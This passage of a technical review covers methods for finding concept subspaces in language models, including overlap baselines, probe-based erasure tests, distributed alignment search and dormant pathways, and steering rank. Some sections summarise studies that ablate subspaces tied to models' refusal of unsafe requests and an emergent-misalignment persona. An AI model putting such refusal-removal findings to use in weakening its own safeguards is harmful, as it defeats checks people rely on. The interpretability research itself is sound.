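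Average angles also need a baseline at the same rank. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe to predict the correct answer to a question and another to predict the answer the model would choose. With four options, each probe's weights span at most four dimensions. The average angle between the two subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 in later layers, compared with 88.7 for random subspaces of the same rank. An average of 79 degrees would therefore be good evidence of alignment in this experiment, but by Aubrun's formula it is also the average for two random 40-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space.

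Two concept subspaces can overlap more than random subspaces do even when the concepts are unrelated. Activations tend to vary mostly along a few directions, so subspaces estimated from any two sets of text are likely to share some of them. Some studies use stricter baselines. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) compares the rank-eight subspaces that a model uses for answers in two languages, with both random subspaces and subspaces from independently trained models as baselines.

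*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) used real concepts as the baseline. It studied seven categories of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm, in the text encoders that image generators use to represent prompts. The angles between the unsafe categories were similar to those between unrelated harmless categories, and unlike those between groups of dog breeds, which are related to each other. The seven categories therefore seem to have little in common beyond what unrelated concepts share.

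The same study also shows that small samples limit the overlap one can expect, so two estimates of the same concept can look like different concepts. It estimated one category's subspace twice, from separate sets of five terms, and found large angles between the two estimates. The angles shrank as the sets grew to 20 terms.

### Overlap between personas, styles and opinions

Two projects report overlaps between concepts in language models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* ran a model on identical responses, each preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences between the resulting activations gave a four-dimensional persona subspace in each of four domains, including code and sport. The study built subspaces for style and topic in the same way, then combined the domains into an eight-dimensional core for each concept.

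The other project used conceptors, which are matrices that scale each direction by a weight between 0 and 1. The earlier of the team's two papers, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), compared the top ten directions for sentiment, political leaning and depression in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The paper gives no chance baseline, so the table uses k/d, where d is the model's width, roughly 2,000 to 3,600.

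| Comparison | Rank | Overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in different domains | 4 | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
| Style in different domains | 4 | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Persona and style | 8 | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
| Persona and topic | 8 | 0.097 | 0.0016 |
| Sentiment and political leaning | 10 | 0.19 | 0.003–0.005 |
| Political leaning and depression | 10 | 0.20 | 0.003–0.005 |
| Sentiment and depression | 10 | 0.34 | 0.003–0.005 |
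| Views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights | 10 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

Every pair overlaps far more than random subspaces would. The persona study emphasises that its first figure is 657 times chance, but persona and topic, which it treats as distinct, still overlap at 62 times chance. In models this wide, overlap exceeds the chance level of k/d so easily that the ratio between the two can't separate related concepts from unrelated ones.

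Both projects therefore judge how separate two concepts are by the overlap itself. The persona study set a limit of 0.30 in advance, and the conceptor paper describes sentiment and political leaning, at 0.19, as "near-orthogonal". That description is reasonable if it means that removing one concept also removes about a fifth of the other's squared length. The paper also says that suppressing sentiment preserves at least 80% of the structure for both politics and depression. By the same calculation, however, completely removing sentiment's ten directions would preserve only 66% for depression.

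The persona study also reports that persona overlaps with itself across domains 2.8 times as much as it overlaps with style, but it measures the first overlap at rank four and the second at rank eight. Dividing by the rank does not make them comparable, because two subspaces that share exactly one direction have an overlap of 0.25 at rank four and 0.125 at rank eight. Persona may well be more than style, since an overlap of 0.182 leaves most of the persona core outside the style core, but the ratio is weak evidence for this.

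Preprocessing may account for part of the conceptor overlaps. The formula in the earlier paper does not subtract the average activation, which is likely to be similar for any set of English sentences. If the overlap calculation did not subtract it either, the average could take up one of the ten directions for every concept. That would add about 0.1 to each overlap, which is about half of the 0.19 for sentiment and politics. The order of the pairs is more reliable than the exact values. In the later paper, which covers five models, sentiment and depression again overlapped more with each other than either did with political leaning.

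The two concepts could be controlled separately despite their high overlap. On multiple-choice questions, a conceptor designed to keep views on abortion and suppress views on LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the answer about only abortion from 0.20 to 0.27. It lowered the probability of the answer about only LGBTQ rights from 0.31 to 0.22. An overlap of 0.50 at rank ten still leaves, on average, half of each subspace outside the other.

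### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Perpendicular directions can carry the same information. In the earlier example of a network that stores a variable twice, as h = (y, y), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an overlap of 0, but a probe can read y from either. Similarly, in the multiple-choice experiment, the subspaces for the correct answer and the chosen answer were almost perpendicular in later layers, but the activations projected onto them were still related. Their similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces.

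Naowarat and colleagues instead train probes to test what a subspace contains. Two of their four measures concern the concept itself, and the other two concern a second concept that the researcher wants to keep separate.

| Measure | What the probe predicts | Where it looks | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept | Inside the subspace | High accuracy |
| Leakage | The concept | Outside the subspace | Low accuracy |
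| Purity | The other concept | Inside the subspace | High error |
| Interference | The other concept | Outside the subspace | Low error |

The subspace contains the concept when retention is high and leakage is low, and it is disentangled from the other concept when purity is high and interference is low. Naowarat and colleagues use one set of data to estimate the subspace, another to train the probes and a third to test them.

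They applied the measures to the two genders and 28 professions, using BERT's activations on the biographies from the erasure experiments, and estimated each subspace in several ways, including LEACE. The table gives percentages. The "best possible" rows come from probes on the whole activation and from always guessing the most common label.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
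|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, best possible | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, covariance method | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, random subspace | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Profession, best possible | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

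Gender and profession look disentangled when the gender subspace is tested, but entangled when the profession subspace is. Removing the gender subspace raised the error on profession by only about one percentage point, and a probe inside that subspace predicted profession no better than guessing. Removing the LEACE subspace for profession raised the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, and a probe inside that subspace predicted gender with 73% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for guessing.

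Naowarat and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to dimension. Gender takes up one direction out of 768, so removing it is unlikely to disturb a concept spread over many others, and 28 professions are hard to tell apart along one line. Because purity is measured by accuracy, the gender subspace can also have perfect purity and still carry information about profession. If the same profession is the most common among both men and women, knowing someone's gender never changes the best guess, even if it makes nursing or surgery much more likely.

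Interference is better evidence of entanglement than purity. A probe could predict gender with 95% accuracy from 28 random directions, so gender must be easy to read almost anywhere in these activations. The LEACE subspace for profession carries less readable gender information than a random one of about the same size. But removing the random subspace did not affect gender at all.

Purity can change even when the subspace does not. The covariance method and LEACE both use the subspace spanned by the differences between class means, and their leakage and interference are almost identical. However, the covariance method projects activations onto this subspace orthogonally, while LEACE projects them obliquely. A probe could predict gender with 99% accuracy from the covariance method's projection and 73% from LEACE's. Whether this subspace counts as pure therefore also depends on how one divides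 an activation into parts inside and outside it.

Retention also needs a baseline. After BERT had been fine-tuned to predict profession, a probe reached 84.1% accuracy on both a random subspace and the whole activation, so high retention alone would have made the random subspace look like a profession subspace.

### Enlarging a speaker subspace

Rank had a larger effect in the second half of the study, on HuBERT, a model trained on recorded speech. Naowarat and colleagues wanted a subspace that contained the speaker's identity but not the phones, the individual speech sounds. They used the eleventh layer, which has 768 dimensions.

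A subspace of 40 dimensions was enough when estimated from the same 40 speakers used for testing. It worked much less well on 40 different speakers. A probe inside the LEACE subspace identified the new speakers only 48.9% of the time, while one outside it reached 54.4%. The new speakers apparently differ partly along directions that can't be found from the first group.

The researchers then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and varied its size. Purity and interference are error rates for phones.

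| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% | 73.5% | 13.2% |
| 400 | 76.7% | 8.7% | 44.9% | 15.2% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 600 | 78.3% | 5.3% | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |
| Best possible | 80.0% | 2.7% | 92.1% | 12.2% |

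At 40 dimensions, the speaker subspace contains almost no information about phones but misses much of the information about the speaker's identity. At 700, it captures the speaker's identity but also almost all the information about phones. A researcher could use the first result to argue that the two concepts are separate, or the second to argue that they are inseparable.

The second argument would be weak, because 700 dimensions are 91% of the layer's dimensions, and almost anything the model represents would be readable from a subspace that large. The C − 1 rule does not prevent this, since 1,172 speakers allow 1,171 dimensions, more than the layer has.

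The figures at intermediate sizes are more informative. Removing 500 dimensions, or 65% of the layer, raised the phone error only from 12.2% to 17.1%, so the remaining 268 dimensions still represent phones well. A probe inside a random 40-dimensional subspace had a phone error of 42.3%, about the same as a probe inside the 400-dimensional speaker subspace. The speaker subspace therefore seems to overlap little with phone information until it is so large that overlap is unavoidable. The study does not report results for random subspaces of 100 or more dimensions, which would show how much of the fall in purity comes from size alone.

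Naowarat and colleagues conclude that removing all linear information about speakers necessarily harms phone recognition. This is true of the subspaces they tested, but most of the harm comes from removing the last few percentage points of speaker leakage. Enlarging the removed subspace from 500 to 700 dimensions reduces leakage by 3.2 points and raises phone error by 19.5.

Park, Lee and Shim found a similar trade-off for unsafe content in text encoders. A small subspace estimated from six of the seven unsafe categories captured much less of the seventh. Removing larger subspaces increasingly distorted harmless prompts about topics such as medical emergencies and combat sports, and eventually harmless prompts in general.

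### Overlap and side effects

If overlap measures what two concepts share, it should help predict which other behaviours change when removing the subspace for one behaviour. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its main experiment used five categories of request that models often refuse, such as requests for copyrighted material and for help with deception.

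For each category, they took 100 requests and gave the model each one twice, once with an instruction to be as helpful as possible and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. They subtracted one activation from the other and applied PCA to the differences. The main steps were then:

1. Find the two components most closely related to the model's preference for refusing or complying, and remove them.
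2. Keep the top two components of what remains as the category's subspace, and measure its overlap with the others.
3. Return to the differences before step 1, take their top two components, and remove those from the activations while the model runs.
4. Measure how far the model's preference for refusing changes on each category of request.

The researchers chose rank two because it is the smallest rank with any structure beyond a single direction and because rank three caused more side effects. They compared the ranks in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. They measured effects as changes in the difference between the log-probabilities for refusing and complying.

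| Rank | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Removing a category's subspace affected that category much more than the others at rank one, but affected the others more at rank three. Whether the categories look fairly separate or thoroughly entangled therefore depends on the rank. Choosing the rank by the size of the side effects is also awkward when the study is meant to measure them.

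Before applying PCA, the researchers subtracted the average difference between refusing and complying, so their first component describes how the requests vary around that average. The rank-one result therefore does not test the usual difference-of-means direction, which may be one reason its effect was weak. The researchers also report that categories overlapped strongly at rank one, where the side effects were smallest. If overlap caused the side effects, one would expect the opposite.

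At rank two, the average overlap between categories was 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B. Random subspaces had an overlap of about 0.0005, as k/d predicts, and removing them had 147 to 319 times less effect, so the categories clearly share something. However, the size of the overlap is a poor predictor of the size of the side effects. Llama's overlap was more than twice Gemma's, but averaged over the last 12 layers, removing a category's subspace affected other categories 91% as much as the category itself in Llama, 96% as much in Mistral and 94% as much in Gemma.

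Within each model, the correlation between overlap and side effects depended on how many decision components the researchers removed in step 1.

| Components removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, overlap | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B, correlation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B, overlap | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B, correlation | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
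| Mistral-7B, overlap | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, correlation | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

The side effects are the same in every column, because the ablation uses the subspaces from before step 1. The average overlap hardly changes either. Yet in Llama the correlation falls from 0.54 to nearly zero. With two components removed, as in the main experiment, overlap accounts for about 18% of the variation in side effects in Llama and less than 5% in the other two models.

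One reason for the weak relationship is that overlap is symmetric when both subspaces have the same rank, but the side effects are not. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests had a large effect on sexual and harmful requests, but removing the subspaces for those requests had much less effect on deceptive ones, so no single number for each pair could predict both effects. The experiment's design probably contributes too. The researchers measured overlap after removing the decision components, but the ablations could still delete those components, and the outcome they measured was the decision itself. Two categories with little overlap in step 2 could therefore affect each other strongly through the directions that step 1 had excluded.

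Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose that side effects also depend on how closely a category's subspace aligns with the decision components. In the smaller models, the largest side effects mostly occurred when the two overlapped heavily and the angle between them was small. The results for larger models are less consistent. The correlation between overlap and side effects was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B had a different pattern. In one analysis in the appendix on these models, larger angles were associated with stronger side effects, but in another, the strongest effects again occurred at small angles.

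## Patching a learned subspace

In the experiments on overlap, researchers estimated a subspace first and then measured what happened when they removed it. They can also work in the other direction, by choosing an effect and searching for a subspace that produces it. The usual tool for this is patching, which replaces part of an activation instead of deleting it. If h is the activation on the original input, h′ the activation on a source input, and the columns of U an orthonormal basis, the patched activation is

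h + UUᵀ(h′ − h).

The part inside the subspace now comes from the source, and the rest stays as it was.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023 as a way to learn the subspace. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about what the subspace contains. In the study of months and weekdays by Feucht and colleagues, for example, the original prompt might ask for the month two months after April, and the source prompt for the month six months after October. Each hypothesis predicts a different answer after patching:

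- If the subspace contains the starting month, the answer should be December, two months after October.
- If it contains the number of months to add, the answer should be October, six months after April.
- If it contains the result, the answer should be April, the same as for the source prompt.

The researcher also fixes the rank k in advance. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and patch the current k-dimensional subspace from the source into the original.
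2. Compare the model's output with the answer that the hypothesis predicts.
3. Adjust the k directions to make that answer more likely, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

The usual measure of success is interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the method's inventors, write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an accuracy of 100% means the hypothesis faithfully describes how the network behaves under the interventions tested, and that a higher score justifies more confidence. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful patch does not establish that the model normally stores the variable in this subspace and uses it there, a further conclusion that researchers often want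 to draw.

### A dormant pathway at rank one and rank two

Patching along one direction changes the output as predicted only if the two inputs' activations differ along that direction and moving along it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from unrelated sources.

Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors. The activation's component along a varies with the concept but doesn't affect later layers. Its component along b would affect later layers if it changed, but it is the same for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call b dormant. Suppose the source activation h′ and the original activation h differ by δ along a, so h′ − h = δa. Patching a alone changes the activation but has no effect on later layers, and patching b alone leaves the activation unchanged.

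Now patch the single direction v = (a + b)/√2. The difference between the inputs along v is δ/√2, so the patch adds

(δ/√2)v = (δ/2)a + (δ/2)b.

The patch moves b by δ/2, to a value it never takes on normal inputs, and the output changes. A researcher would conclude that v carries the concept.

Patching the whole plane spanned by a and b adds δa and leaves the component along b unchanged, so the output stays the same. The plane contains both v and (a − b)/√2. Patching the second direction shifts the component along b by −δ/2, which cancels the shift from patching v. The same two inputs therefore give a positive result at rank one and a negative result at rank two.

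Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this happens. It turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs the third coordinate plus twice the second, which equals x. The first axis is a and the second is b. The table shows the results of patching from x = 5 into x = 1.

| Subspace patched | Rank | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| b | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
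| (a + b)/√2 | 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Plane of a and b | 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third axis | 1 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole activation | 3 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

On normal inputs, the third coordinate passes x to the output, and the first two never contribute anything. Yet patching (a + b)/√2 works just as well as patching the third coordinate.

The direction v does not have to be an equal mixture of a and b. If v is at an angle α to a, the patch moves b by δ·cos α·sin α. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, and at 30 degrees it is still 87% of that maximum.

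Raising the rank does not necessarily prevent the problem. If a 100-dimensional subspace contains (a + b)/√2 and 99 directions along which activations never vary, patching it has the same effect as patching (a + b)/√2 alone. The problem disappears only when the subspace also includes a − b.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name.

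Layer 8 also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. It expands the activation from 768 to 3,072 dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to 768. The last step must discard at least 2,304 dimensions, so there could be many directions that vary with the names but cannot affect the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

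Makelov and colleagues used alignment search to find one direction for name position inside the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then split each direction into a part that later computation can read and a part that it can't. No part of the residual stream is completely unreadable, so there they based the split on what the name-copying heads read. They repeated the experiment with 100 directions, splitting each in the same way to get 200.

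In the table, "preference removed" is the average reduction in how much higher the model's log-probability is for the correct name than for the wrong one. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher log-probability on average. "Flipped" is the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP, preference removed | MLP, flipped | Residual stream, preference removed | Residual stream, flipped |
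|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 124% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction | 47% | 4.2% | 141% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63.1% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 0.0% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 100 learned directions | 62% | 13% | 190% | 89% |
| 200 directions after splitting | 17% | 2% | 200% | 86% |

The MLP results closely match the small example. Patching the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, but patching either of its parts alone has little effect, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model. The last two rows repeat the rank-one and rank-two comparison in a real model. Patching the 200-dimensional subspace has much less effect than patching the 100-dimensional subspace it contains.

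In the residual stream, the learned directions keep their effect after splitting. Makelov and colleagues also found a cosine of 0.78 between the single learned direction there and the direction that most changes which name the copying heads attend to. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote name position to the learned direction. These results are good evidence that GPT-2 uses that direction.

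The MLP direction does not seem to depend on anything the MLP has learned. When Makelov and colleagues ran the search on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They argue that any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream is likely to contain such a direction.

### Factual recall and model editing

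Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with factual statements in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. They took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and learned one MLP direction for each pair. Patching that direction often made the model give the second fact's answer to the first fact's prompt. The effect largely disappeared when they patched only the readable part of the direction or the whole MLP activation.

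This may explain why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't appear to store. Hase and colleagues found this with ROME, which changes a stored fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every one-direction patch of this kind, there is a rank-one weight edit with the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. In layers 20 to 35, they also closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction, and the intervention stopped working once they removed the direction's unreadable part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway, so its success does not show where the model stores the fact. The edit may still be a good way to change the model's answer.

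### What Wu and colleagues dispute

Wu and colleagues reproduced the main measurements on GPT-2. One direction had an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They disagree with the original paper about what these results mean.

One objection from Wu and colleagues is that the test for a dormant pathway can reject a genuine pathway. In the small network, the output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so the part of the third axis that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with this vector, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to classify the correct axis as an illusion.

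However, this calculation uses a vector of length 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' test patches the subspace that the readable part spans, which requires rescaling the vector to length one. The output is then 5, so the third axis passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the patching formula shows that it makes it smaller. Their broader point still holds in a different form, because (a + b)/√2 also passes. Its readable part lies along (0, 2, 1) too, so this test can't distinguish the two directions in the small network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

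They also consider the MLP effect too weak to need explaining. GPT-2 answers about 92% of the test sentences correctly, and their own work on another model found interchange accuracies of about 85%, so they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that a patch can halve a preference without changing any answers. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one component that removes almost half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. This seems reasonable for name position, which four heads write and three others mainly read.

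The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu and colleagues point out that the hypothesis was also trivial, since it predicted only that the model would return the source's answer. Many directions could satisfy it without revealing how the model recalls facts. The experiment still supports the explanation of ROME, which also edits one fact at a time.

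The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues see directions like (a + b)/√2 as real features of distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that one could rotate the small network's coordinates so that this direction passes the input to the output and the others look disconnected or dormant. One could also say that a + b and a − b both carry the concept and always cancel. They find this implausible in a real transformer, since it would have to happen in almost every MLP between two communicating components. Their best evidence is the random-weight experiment, which the reply does not discuss. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises.

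The evidence favours Makelov and colleagues on whether GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to track name position. Whether the pathway is dormant matters less to a researcher who only wants to change the model's answer.

### A subspace for in-context learning

A more recent paper, *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), patched a much larger subspace to study how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in its prompt. They used 34 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, with 12 examples per prompt. They worked at layer 30, where the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

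Tang and colleagues computed the covariance between the activation at the last token and the output vector for the first token of the correct answer, and kept enough directions to account for 98% of its squared size. They did not search for a subspace that made patching succeed. Their rule gave 73 dimensions in the main experiment. The number fell from 69 to about 61 as they used more data to estimate the subspace, and was between 68 and 74 when they varied the number of examples in the prompt. The same rule gave 45 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and 92 for a translation task in Llama. They do not report patching at other ranks, so a smaller subspace might have worked as well.

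They then patched from a prompt with good examples into a baseline prompt for the same question. The paper describes the baseline both as a prompt with shuffled answers and as one without examples.

| What they patched | Dimensions | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside it | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
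| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

In Qwen, patching the learned subspace closed 83.7% of the gap, while patching everything outside it lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%. On the translation task, patching the subspace closed only 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for patching the whole activation.

A dormant pathway is an unlikely explanation for these results. Patching the whole activation works here but not in GPT-2's MLP, and the experiment uses the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Tang and colleagues also tried to make the model use a different relation from the one in its prompt. Patching the learned subspace succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same rank, 3.3% for one estimated from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no patch. These controls show that the choice of directions matters, but they would not rule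 out a dormant pathway on their own, because a random subspace is unlikely to contain the right mixture of a and b. A random 73-dimensional subspace also transfers, on average, only 1.8% of the squared difference between two activations.

The information outside the subspace is sometimes useful. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues added the changes caused by the examples to a run without any. With 12 examples, adding only the part inside the subspace gave about 66% accuracy, adding only the part outside gave 58%, and the full model reached 75%. If accuracy without examples was about 40%, as in the main experiment, the outside part alone restored roughly half of the gain, which is hard to reconcile with the 0% in the table.

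They also added noise of equal total size inside and outside the subspace, and found that noise inside did much more damage. But the subspace has 73 dimensions and the rest of the space has 4,023, so the noise inside was about seven times as strong along each direction. This difference in dimension could account for some of the extra damage.

It is also unclear whether the subspace represents the task or just the answer. Tang and colleagues fitted it to the output vectors of correct answers near the end of the network, then patched between two runs on the same question. The patch could therefore have transferred "Paris" instead of the instruction to name a capital. Patching from a question about France into one about Japan would help separate these explanations, because the patched run should produce "Tokyo" if the subspace represents the task and "Paris" if it represents the answer.

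### Extra dimensions and held-out tests

Alignment search has more freedom to fit its training data as the rank rises. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, that is 4,095 numbers at rank 1, 32,704 at rank 8 and 65,280 at rank 16. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on 3,584 pairs of prompts. Raising the rank need not worsen the fit to the training data, because the search can choose an extra direction along which the training inputs do not differ.

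Feucht and colleagues tried every rank from 1 to 8, and continued to 16 for hours and ordinary addition because accuracy had not passed 90%. The table gives the best interchange accuracy at layer 18 on held-out pairs, with the rank in brackets. The best rank was usually the largest they tried.

| Task | Starting value | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% (8) | 97.5% (8) | 85.2% (8) |
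| Weekdays | 98.7% (8) | 98.5% (8) | 98.3% (8) |
| Hours | 94.0% (16) | 95.6% (14) | 94.3% (16) |
| Addition | 61.7% (16) | 63.8% (15) | 96.6% (16) |

The ranks may be larger than necessary. Wu and colleagues tried a version of the method that learns the rank during training, starting from half of the available dimensions. For name position in GPT-2, it performed about as well as a single direction but kept roughly 114 of the 768 dimensions (about 15%) in one part of layer 8.

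A high rank is less of an advantage when the hypothesis is harder to satisfy. To isolate the starting month, the patch must change the month without changing the number added, so replacing the whole activation would fail. The result of the addition is an easier target because the predicted answer is the source's answer, so replacing the whole activation could satisfy that hypothesis at any layer where the answer is already present.

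Held-out data also helps, but how much depends on what the researcher holds out. There were only 98 weekday prompts, and the model answered about 70 correctly. Feucht and colleagues drew both training and test pairs from these, so most test pairs must have combined prompts already used in the search. They also chose the best rank by its accuracy on the test pairs, which slightly inflates the reported figures.

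Patching from month prompts into addition problems was a harder test, because they had trained each task's subspace separately and combined the two only for patching. Even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, 63% of patches produced the correct sum. A subspace that only fitted the training prompts would be unlikely to do this.

Makelov and colleagues measured overfitting by training single directions on sentences with only two names and one template. The directions worked much better on those sentences than on the full range of names and templates. But even on the training sentences, the effect was small in layers far from the ones that handle name position, so overfitting alone did not produce a strong result anywhere. They did not repeat this test at higher ranks, where the search has more freedom.

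Held-out data cannot rule out a dormant pathway. The MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used to find it, because its unreadable part varies with name position in new sentences too. To detect the problem, a researcher has to check whether the model itself writes the variable to the learned subspace. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write strongly to the subspace for the result of addition. Zeroing these neurons lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%.

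## Steering with one direction or with several

Patching changes each activation by a different amount, because the change depends on both the source and the original input. Steering usually adds the same vector to every activation. A fixed vector built from k directions is still a single vector, so the rank k means something different in steering than in patching.

### What the rank means when steering adds a vector

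If a researcher adds fixed amounts c₁, …, cₖ of k directions, the activation becomes

h + c₁u₁ + … + cₖuₖ = h + v,

where v is the sum of the k terms. Adding v directly would make exactly the same edit. A larger k only gives the researcher more vectors to choose from. Suppose the most effective vector points along w = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). If the search covers only the first axis, the best available direction has a cosine of 0.6 with w. Adding the second axis raises this to 0.88, and adding the third raises it to 1. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* uses k in this sense for additive steering, but its ablations remove all k dimensions.

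One way to count the dimensions of an intervention is to collect the changes it makes across all inputs and find the dimension of their span.

| Intervention | Change to h | Dimensions the changes span |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed combination of k directions | The same v every time | 1 |
| Coefficients computed from each input | A different vector for each input | Up to k |
| Coefficients sampled at random | A different vector for each sample | k |
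| Ablation of k directions | −UUᵀh | Up to k |

The earlier example, with spring, summer, autumn and winter at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), shows when the number of directions matters. Adding the single vector (−3, 0) makes every season look like autumn, moving each to within 19 degrees of autumn's direction, but the new points are two to four times as far from the centre as any real season. No fixed vector can turn each season into the next one, because the required changes, (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), are all different and average to zero. A single vector also can't produce all four seasons from the same starting point.

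The same algebra applies when a researcher adds steering vectors to produce several behaviours at once. In one layer of a model studied in *ORBIT* (2026), the directions for concise and expert answers had a cosine of −0.45, while those for casual and empathetic answers had a cosine of 0.46. Adding one unit of each direction therefore moves the activation 0.55 units along each direction in the first pair and 1.46 units along each in the second. The combined vector can be too weak or too strong for both behaviours, even though the researcher chose a strength for each.

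### Searching for one good vector

Many steering experiments use the same layer for every concept. If a vector fails there, the concept may need more directions, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that the second explanation is often correct. They studied 20 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, ranging from general styles such as hedging to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they:

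1. Generated five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. Combining them gave 500 contrast vectors at each layer.
2. Averaged the 500 vectors into one steering vector per layer.
3. Tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength, using earlier scores to choose the next combination.
4. Had another language model rate the steered answers to 100 new questions from 0 to 100, once for how strongly they expressed the concept and once for coherence. The average of the two ratings is the utility.

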